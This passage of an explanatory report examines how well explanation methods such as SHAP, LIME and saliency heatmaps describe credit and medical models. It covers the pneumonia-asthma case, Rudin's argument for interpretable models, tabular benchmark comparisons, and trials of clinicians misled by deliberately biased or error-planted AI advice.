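Much of this disagreement is between closely related inputs. A credit file may record mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate inputs, and two tools may pick different ones. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the overlap between the successful SHAP tools rose from 1.8 to 2.3. Refusal letters usually give reasons this broad. But the study could not test the wording that applicants would have received,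 because the bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs from the companies.

The logistic regression is a useful check because anyone can read its whole calculation, but the same four SHAP tools still shared only 2.4 of four reasons on it, on average. The companies had made different choices. One, for example, considered only numerical inputs whose effect always ran in the same direction. Even when a model's calculation is readable, someone still has to decide which parts of it count as the principal reasons.

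Companies in the study also used their tools to look for changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the tools suggested eight changes on average, and these worked for 80% of applicants. For the boosted trees, they suggested 62 changes, which worked for only 36%. The most successful tool reached 98%, but it needed an average of 235 changes per person, too many for anyone to act on.

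These figures probably overstate the difficulty. Paying off a card improves dozens of inputs at once, but the companies had no information about which inputs tend to move together. Many of the 3,000 people were also far from approval. Even so, lenders that hope to satisfy European law with a short counterfactual explanation may find that no short one works for many refusals by a complex model.

These findings come from 2022 tools and fairly basic models, which had not been repeatedly tested and revised as a lender's own model would be. SHAP may not rank above LIME in current products. The two tests are likely to stay useful for longer, since a lender can run them on its own model without knowing the true reasons for the model's decisions.

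### What people do when explanations conflict

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods produce conflicting results. One participant described two explanations of the same loan denial that differed on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against the denial.

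The participants cared most about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. The strictest counts a shared input only if it also has the same rank and direction in both. They compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of data. Disagreement was generally greater on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs than on a criminal justice dataset with seven. Disagreement was at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression.

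In a separate study, 25 researchers and industry practitioners looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. This shows that people trust SHAP but does not establish that its explanations are accurate.

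The study shows that disagreement is common, but not that any particular explanation is wrong. SHAP and LIME measure different things, so both can be correct and still rank the inputs differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A bank would then have fewer discrepancies to explain to its validators. But two methods can agree on the wrong reasons, so their agreement is reassuring only if each has passed a separate test of faithfulness.

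### What the impossibility theorem proves

A positive SHAP value for card use does not guarantee that an applicant would lower her risk by using her cards less. Many people read SHAP values as advice of this kind, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the inference can fail completely.

Suppose a model predicts risk from a single input, the share of their card limits that applicants use. The predicted risk is 5% at 10% use, climbs to 40% at 60% use, and then falls to 30% at 80% use. Compared with a reference applicant at 10%, an applicant at 80% gets a SHAP value of +25 percentage points for card use. But if she cuts her use to 70%, her predicted risk rises to 35%. The SHAP value correctly measures the difference in predicted risk between her and the reference applicant, but it doesn't show how her risk would change if she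 used slightly more or less of her limits.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the gap between the model's output and the reference average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the possible models are varied enough, any attribution is compatible with any model behavior near the applicant. Models made of a few straight segments are varied enough, and ordinary neural networks can reproduce them.

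Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether increasing an input would raise or lower a model's output. In the worst case, their success rate on models where the output rises and their success rate on models where it falls add up to at most 1, so they do no better than tossing a coin.

This worst-case result does not prove that SHAP usually misleads. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which SHAP gets the direction right. Lenders can also constrain a model so that its predicted risk never falls when, say, missed payments increase, and one company in the FinRegLab study did so for most of its inputs. The constraint rules out the reversal in the card example, but it does not show how much a change would help, because the predicted risk could still be flat around the applicant and steep elsewhere.

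Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on ordinary models. They trained small neural networks on five standard data tables, including one of credit approvals, and on three image sets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with what the attribution suggested. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably.

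This result seems to conflict with FinRegLab's because the two studies tested different things. Bilodeau and colleagues tested predictions about small changes to one input. In the FinRegLab study, Blattner and colleagues tested whether four inputs together distinguished refused people from accepted ones, which is closer to the comparison that SHAP makes. The evidence therefore supports using SHAP, with care, to list the main reasons for a refusal, but gives little support for using it to advise applicants on what to change.

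To advise an applicant, a lender would do better to change the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach, and calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in a group of ten inputs. Checking a few realistic changes for one applicant would take far fewer runs.

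### When an irrelevant input gets the highest score

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, make a different criticism, which applies even if the software calculates Shapley values exactly. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some smallest possible set of inputs whose values guarantee the result, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs, A, B, C and D. The tree gives 1 if A is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. For a person with none of the four, the result is 0. The absence of B, C and D guarantees this result whether or not A is present, so A is irrelevant. Yet A has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at +0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

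This happens because the Shapley value also depends on the model's outputs for people with other profiles. Of the 16 possible profiles, three produce a 1, and A is absent in all three. Learning that A is absent raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, even though A makes no difference once this person's other values are known.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked every function of four yes-or-no inputs except the two that always give the same answer, 65,534 in all. For 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one in at least one case. For 1.9%, an irrelevant input scored highest in at least one case. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because each function covers 16 cases and is counted even if only one is affected. The paper's counts imply that an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in about 10% of all cases and scored highest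 in about 0.16%.

The SHAP tools that did best in the FinRegLab study ranked inputs by how far they pushed toward the actual result. They would have left A out, because its score has the opposite sign from the others. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defense of SHAP, because A plays no part in keeping the result at 0 or in changing it. They also found functions in which an irrelevant input had the same sign as a relevant one and a larger score. By their counts, this happened in about 1% of cases, so ranking by direction removes most, but not all, of the problem.

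A stronger defense is that the Shapley value doesn't measure relevance in this logical sense. It guarantees a score of zero only for an input that doesn't affect the output for anyone, and A affects it for some people. On this view, the example shows that "importance" has two meanings. That is a fair answer to the mathematical objection, but it doesn't help a lender much, because an applicant whose letter lists A as a main reason will assume that A mattered in her case.

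How often this happens in real credit models is unknown. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that checking every possible function is feasible only for a few inputs. The four-input study also treated all profiles as equally likely, whereas some borrower profiles are more common than others. In the same researchers' earlier experiments, the SHAP software's output had little or no correlation with the exact Shapley values, which may be a more immediate concern for users.

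Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), who criticise current SHAP scores, still argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley values. They propose a new definition of SHAP scores that avoids the known flaws. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists alternatives from other researchers, including indices that political scientists use to measure voting power. A lender that adopts one of these would still have to choose a reference group and test the resulting reasons.

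### Retraining the model can change the reasons

Lenders retrain their models as new data arrive. An applicant refused by both the old and new versions might reasonably expect the same reasons, but lenders can't easily guarantee this when inputs are closely related. If payments 30 days late and 60 days late nearly always occur together, a model can rely on either and be about equally accurate. Small differences in the training data may determine which it uses.

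*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, which differs from the sense Bilodeau and colleagues use.) Suppose one version of the model relies more on 30-day delays and an equally good version relies more on 60-day delays. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each version, so it can't be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two inputs unordered, which makes it incomplete. The paper includes a proof checked by the software Lean.

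The effect depends on the type of model and is most extreme for Lasso, a method that often keeps one of several similar inputs and drops the rest. Blattner and colleagues used Lasso to choose the 44 inputs for their simple models, so even the reasons given for those models' decisions may have depended partly on which of two near-duplicates Lasso kept.

The FinRegLab study compared different models built from the same data, not retrained versions of one model. With the successful SHAP tools, the boosted trees and the larger neural network shared only 30% of their reasons for the same applicants. Two versions of one model should be more alike than that, so this result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

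A lender could measure how much explanations vary by training the model ten times with different random starting points, explaining the same refusals each time and counting how many of the top four reasons stay the same. If related inputs keep swapping places in the ranking, the simplest remedy is to group them and tell the applicant about "late payments", without ranking 30-day delays against 60-day ones. Averaging the explanations over several versions of the model would also make them more stable, but the average might not describe the version that refused the applicant, unless the lender uses all the versions together to make its decisions.

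### Small edits to a text

Banks and insurers also use models to sort complaints, claims notes and other text, and a typing error in the text should not change the explanation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in 64,800 cases in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. To find the most important word in a text, they removed each word in turn and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. They then edited the text, for example by swapping letters, deleting words or translating it into German and back, and measured again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the most important word changed.

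The flip rate averaged 47% for BERT and RoBERTa, two older and fairly small language models. It averaged 12.5% for four newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the largest had the lowest rate, 8.3%. An accuracy test would not have revealed that the older models' explanations were unstable, because their answers hardly ever changed. RoBERTa gave the same answer after practically every edit, but its most important word changed 46.5% of the time.

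Replacing words with synonyms or translating the text into another language and back changed the word ranked most important in about 2% to 3% of cases, for both the older and newer models. Deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for the older models and 20% for the newer ones. Some of these changes are harmless, because deleting the top-ranked word means another has to replace it.

The newer models may also look more stable than they are. When several words tied for first place, the researchers always picked the leftmost. If a model is so confident that removing any single word has almost no effect, many words could tie. The same leftmost word could then win before and after the edit, which would make the explanation stable but uninformative.

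Zhang and colleagues, who work at the business software company Workday, recommend larger models for regulated uses. They estimate that producing explanations with the 70-billion-parameter model costs 636 times as much as with BERT. Their study gives limited support for that expense because it tested the models on film reviews and news articles, not loan files or insurance claims. The newer models were also at least 50 times larger than the older ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of design. As the researchers point out, the flip rate does not measure faithfulness, so a model could highlight the same wrong word every time and get a perfect score.

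## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

A hospital or lender can avoid many of the problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model that people can read directly. The best-known argument for this comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia patients, which *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes and follows up. About one in ten of the patients died. The researchers wanted to predict who was at risk, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Caruana's lecture slides (2017) describe home treatment as antibiotics and an instruction to call if the patient does not feel better.

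One method in the study produced if-then rules. One of these rules assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than to other pneumonia patients, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

### How good treatment looked like low risk

The rule described the data correctly. It went wrong as a guide to treatment in five steps:

1. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.
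2. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.
3. The model received each patient's history, examination and test results, but not the treatment that followed.
4. It therefore linked the low death rate to asthma.
5. A hospital that relied on the score would have sent asthma patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. The model predicts 5%, which is right for the patients in the data, but the hospital needs to know the 25% risk at home. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this failure of alignment. The test patients also received intensive care, so a model that rated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse.

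### Why the researchers rejected the most accurate model

Neural networks made the best predictions in the 1990s study. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still considered them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

A neural network mixes its inputs together through layers of calculation, so it has no single number for the effect of asthma. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern as the rules. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, for example, a network might have rated pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had also rated asthma as protective, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma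 and change it.

Today, a method such as SHAP would probably show that asthma lowered a network's predicted risk. It would be less useful for ruling out other problems, especially those that occur only with unusual combinations of inputs, and it would not fix the model.

### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It has this form:

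log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ turns one input into points that raise or lower the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. Logistic regression is the special case where every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms. In the additive model, the effect of age can stay flat until 50, climb steeply after 66 and level off in very old age.

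The software builds each term from many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It repeats this on 100 random samples of the patients and averages the results. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of inputs that interact. The pneumonia model includes 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brings it to 56 terms in total.

People can plot every term, using a line graph for a single input and a heat map for a pair of inputs. The line graph shows the input's value on the horizontal axis and the points on the vertical axis. Each term's points average zero across the training patients, so an expert can delete a term without biasing the average prediction. An expert can also redraw a graph by hand.

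The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original study had not flagged. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

Microsoft Research has since developed this approach into the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a modern generalized additive model. EBMs are available in the free software package InterpretML.

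### One patient's score

The example below is for an 82-year-old woman with asthma. The baseline and the points for age come from the paper. The other two values are invented, and all remaining terms are assumed to be zero.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | +0.05 |
| Total | −2.247 |

Her predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^2.247), or 9.6%. If the hospital admits patients with a risk of 10% or more, it sends her home. Deleting the asthma term raises her risk to 12.5%, and changing it to +0.30 raises it to 16.2%. Either edit gets her admitted without retraining the model.

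However, neither edit is a measurement. Deleting the term treats asthma as harmless, and the +0.30 is an expert's guess.

### Accuracy in the two hospital studies

Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained these models on 195,901 patients and tested them on 100,823 others. The AUCs for both tasks were:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
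|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Only the first three models are readable in form. The additive model with pairs came first on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. The pneumonia differences are small, and some may be due to chance, because the test set contained only about 470 deaths. The table doesn't include a neural network, but a later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s on this data.

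### Rudin's argument and the FICO challenge

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She points out that an explanation can't match a black box completely, because one that did could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

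She also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful inputs. Her theoretical reason is that many different models are usually about equally accurate on a limited amount of data. If that set is large, it probably includes an interpretable model. Her practical reason is that people who understand a model can find errors in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

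Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The weaker rule seems more practical because a regulator can check whether a company tried to build an interpretable model more easily than it can prove that nobody could build a good one.

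Rudin's main example from finance is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO supplied about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, with 23 inputs each. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. She writes that the organizers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Award.

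*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, which sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history, and calculates a risk of default from each. It then combines the ten results in a weighted sum. The team also constrained the model so that, for example, a longer credit history could never increase the predicted risk.

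The model had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.800 for both XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, and the best neural network. This difference is small enough to be due to chance. Preparing the data by splitting each input into ranges had a larger effect, raising the AUC of logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801 and that of XGBoost from 0.782 to 0.800.

FICO concluded instead that the winning teams had shown that complex algorithms can be explainable. The two conclusions are compatible, but only Rudin's addresses whether the complexity was necessary. Her example favors her conclusion, since all 23 inputs already had clear meanings. The boosted trees in the FinRegLab study beat logistic regression, but they had far more inputs, and the study did not test an additive model with curves.

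Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations is weaker for counterfactuals, because a lender can check them by running the model again. She replies that they still don't help people combine a score with facts the model didn't include. A judge or doctor who knows such a fact needs to see which factors the model already included.

### Images, text and thousands of inputs

An additive model of a chest X-ray would need a graph for every pixel, and a radiologist would learn nothing from those graphs. INSEAD, a business school, accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option, but recommends simple, rule-based systems for sensitive decisions such as allocating transplant organs.

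For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training data. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its result, and Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But a neural network still computes the resemblance, so a doctor could see which earlier scan the network considered similar without knowing whether it had matched the disease or the type of scanner. Rudin cites a similar problem in an X-ray model that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment.

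Text is easier to handle if someone can turn it into named inputs. The readmission model used summaries of doctors' notes this way. Converting the text loses some of its meaning, and it doesn't help with a chatbot, which has to generate its own text.

The model in the readmission study remained accurate, but it had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and nobody can realistically check that many graphs. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much they added to one patient's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of hospital stays, over the past 3, 6 and 12 months and over the patient's lifetime, so the same recent stays added to the score four times. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the list gives each term's exact contribution, but a reader who looked at only one of the graphs would underestimate how much those stays mattered.

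### How large the accuracy gap is now

Recent comparisons on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns like a loan file, include pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, TabICL and Lexsi Labs' Orion-MSP. These neural networks have already learned from many other tables. They take a new table's past cases as input and make predictions without the usual training on that table.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets. This table shows AUCs on six of them that are relevant to finance, insurance or health:

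| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Best single type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (apparently the FICO data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Insurance policies | 0.736 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Polish company bankruptcy | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |

On the three consumer credit datasets, the EBM scores within 0.004 of the best model, and a readable model can provide most of the improvement over logistic regression. The EBM scores come from combining several versions of the model, which makes the result harder to read, but the best single configuration scored at most 0.004 lower.

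The bankruptcy gap matters more than it may seem because the EBM ranks 3.6% of pairs of failing and surviving companies in the wrong order, about twice the 1.9% for TabPFN, the best model here.

Some gaps are larger still. In predicting a property of proteins, the EBM's typical error was 45% higher than the best model's. On maternal health risk, its log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.557, compared with 0.405 for the best pretrained model (lower is better). A likely reason is that some patterns depend on three or more inputs at once, which pairwise terms can't represent.

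Across all 51 datasets, the ratings imply that the top model would beat the EBM about five times in six. The ratings count a win by 0.001 the same as a large one, so they exaggerate the practical difference on credit data. The benchmark also left out datasets with more than 250,000 training cases and those in which time order matters, so it provides little evidence about how the models would perform on a large bank's records or after drift.

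*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports broadly similar results. The EBM had the highest average AUC across 40 datasets, but on the 24 that were not synthetic, LightGBM, another form of boosted trees, scored slightly higher (0.9094 versus 0.9080). More compact readable models scored between 0.898 and 0.900, so using a model that people can understand quickly may lower AUC by about 0.01.

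*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with pretrained models in screening for heart disease. The EBM reached 0.8430 and TabICL 0.8440. Scoring 88,413 people took the EBM 0.1 seconds and TabICL about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. As the title suggests, the type of model mattered less than leakage, which occurs when an input reveals the answer, as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis would.

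The strongest recent evidence against Rudin comes from *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), in which a black box scored 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The paper concludes that a black box with good explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little insight. But its additive model used splines, a kind of smooth curve, which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than terms built from trees, so some of the gap may come from that choice. The paper also reports that a programming mistake, caught during development, had reversed every LIME explanation. This supports Rudin's warning that a black box with an explainer gives people two systems to debug.

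For ordinary credit data, the gap is usually too small to justify an unreadable model by itself. A bank or hospital should still measure it on its own data, because the exceptions are large and hard to predict. TabArena and the heart disease study both used the second version of TabPFN, from 2025, and newer pretrained models may do better.

### Why a readable model can still be wrong

The pneumonia model's graph for heart rate looked odd because it barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero. If another hospital entered the real figures, the model would produce a score for a heart rate of 80 despite having been trained on no patients with a recorded rate near that value.

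Other graphs are harder to judge. In the graph for age, the risk of death jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently. Either could also be an accident of the sample. The graph shows exactly what the model calculates, but not which of these explanations is true. Retraining the model with a related input added or removed would also change some of the graphs, so the age curve does not isolate the effect of age.

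Correcting a model can lower its score on historical data. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, so deleting the asthma term would probably reduce the model's AUC slightly. A team that always chose the version with the highest score would put the dangerous term back. To measure the true risk of treating asthma patients at home, researchers would need results from patients who had gone without hospital care, and withholding that care just to collect the data would be unethical.

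## An experiment on whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model

Researchers could check the pneumonia model graph by graph, but nobody can do that with a neural network that reads X-rays. A hospital that uses one depends partly on doctors to catch its mistakes, and explanations are supposed to help them. The FDA's criterion that clinicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation relies on the same idea. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomized experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023.

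### What the clinicians saw

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They took the survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. Participants read the patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, and looked at a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, had contributed to the respiratory failure.

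Each clinician began with two cases without AI, which gave a baseline. The Hospitalist reports that the next six cases came with a model's predictions and a ninth came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a standard model that the team had trained to be reasonably accurate, and the other three used a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia score.

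The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see an explanation with each prediction. The explanation was a heatmap, a colored layer over the X-ray that marked the areas that most influenced the model's output. The other 231 participants saw only the predictions.

### How much the heatmaps helped

Without AI, the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 68.3% to 77.8%. The table shows how accuracy changed with each kind of model:

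| Model | Explanation | Accuracy | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have had no effect, slightly reduced accuracy further or recovered up to about two thirds of the loss. Even with the largest of these recoveries, clinicians would have been more accurate without the model.

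A hospital also has to weigh the harm from biased predictions against the benefit of good ones. On these figures, a model without heatmaps would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of its predictions were as bad as the biased ones. With heatmaps, the break-even point would be about 33%. The estimates are too uncertain to show that this difference is real.

The researchers assigned heatmaps at random, so the comparison between participants who saw them and those who did not is fairly strong. The comparison with the baseline is weaker because the baseline was two cases per person, always shown first. The biases were also extreme and affected half of the AI cases, so the 11-point loss is not an estimate of the loss in an ordinary hospital. Participants could not re-examine a real patient and had little time to learn how the model behaved. Two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically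 biased against groups of patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The experiment tested only heatmaps, so it does not show whether another kind of explanation would work better.

### Why a highlighted region may not reveal an error

Heatmaps like these are also known as saliency maps. One simple method measures how quickly the model's score f changes when the brightness xᵢ of a single pixel changes:

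sᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

The software calculates this for every pixel and colors those with the highest values. A related method, class activation mapping, weights each pattern that the network has detected in the image by how strongly it supports the diagnosis. It then shows where the patterns occur, which produces a blurrier map.

Both kinds of map show which parts of the image affected the network's score, but not which features in those parts mattered. If a map highlights the lower left lung, the network may have responded to signs of infection, the edge of the heart or a texture that the scanner produced. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will probably assume it was signs of infection.

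Some biases may not be visible on the map. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a dataset in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on it could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. The map might highlight the heart in every patient, as a doctor would expect, even though the model gives women scores that are too low.

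The age model should have been easier to catch, because its heatmap highlighted bones outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. To avoid this mistake, they had to notice that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, infer that the score was measuring something else, and ignore a number they had already seen without knowing the correct one, which the heatmap could not show.

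Heatmaps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase could be due to chance.

### The "false hope" argument

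Two years before the Michigan experiment, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against relying on explanations at the bedside in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. For decisions about individual patients, they think current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency and reduction in bias that supporters of explainable AI expect. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model, and the doctor still has to interpret it. A plausible explanation can reassure the doctor even when the prediction is wrong. Ghassemi and her coauthors would emphasize validation instead, which means testing thoroughly how well the model performs, including on patients from other hospitals.

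Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in 2021. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

The Michigan results support part of this argument. Heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians, but there was also no sign that they made clinicians more likely to accept biased predictions. Validation would have easily exposed the age model, because comparing its scores with confirmed diagnoses for patients over and under 80 would have shown the excess of pneumonia predictions in the older group.

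However, validation can also miss errors. Researchers found the asthma error in the pneumonia study by reading a model's rules, and an accuracy test would have missed it. This is a better argument for interpretable models than for post-hoc explanations.

Post-hoc explanations are more useful to developers and auditors than to a doctor with one patient. An auditor can look at hundreds of heatmaps without time pressure. One map that highlights bones could be a quirk of the explanation method, but the same pattern in most elderly patients suggests that the model is using age. The auditor can then test that suspicion by measuring the model's errors by age group.

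Developers can also audit a model's explanations. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examines SAIS, a system that rates surgeons' skill. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of its explanations for needle-handling assessments was about 0.54 in operations on smaller prostates and 0.47 on larger ones. The developers then used an additional training method to make the explanations more reliable for the disadvantaged group. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues concerns decisions about individual patients, so it does not rule out this kind of use.

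### Automation bias in doctors who use AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. This bias produces errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

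Experience makes radiologists less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

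Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

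Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set also included three cases with correct advice, so the loss on the flawed cases alone was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

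Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial in which AI advice helped doctors whether it came before or after their own opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone. A reviewer who rejects correct advice can cancel out the benefit of catching the AI's mistakes.

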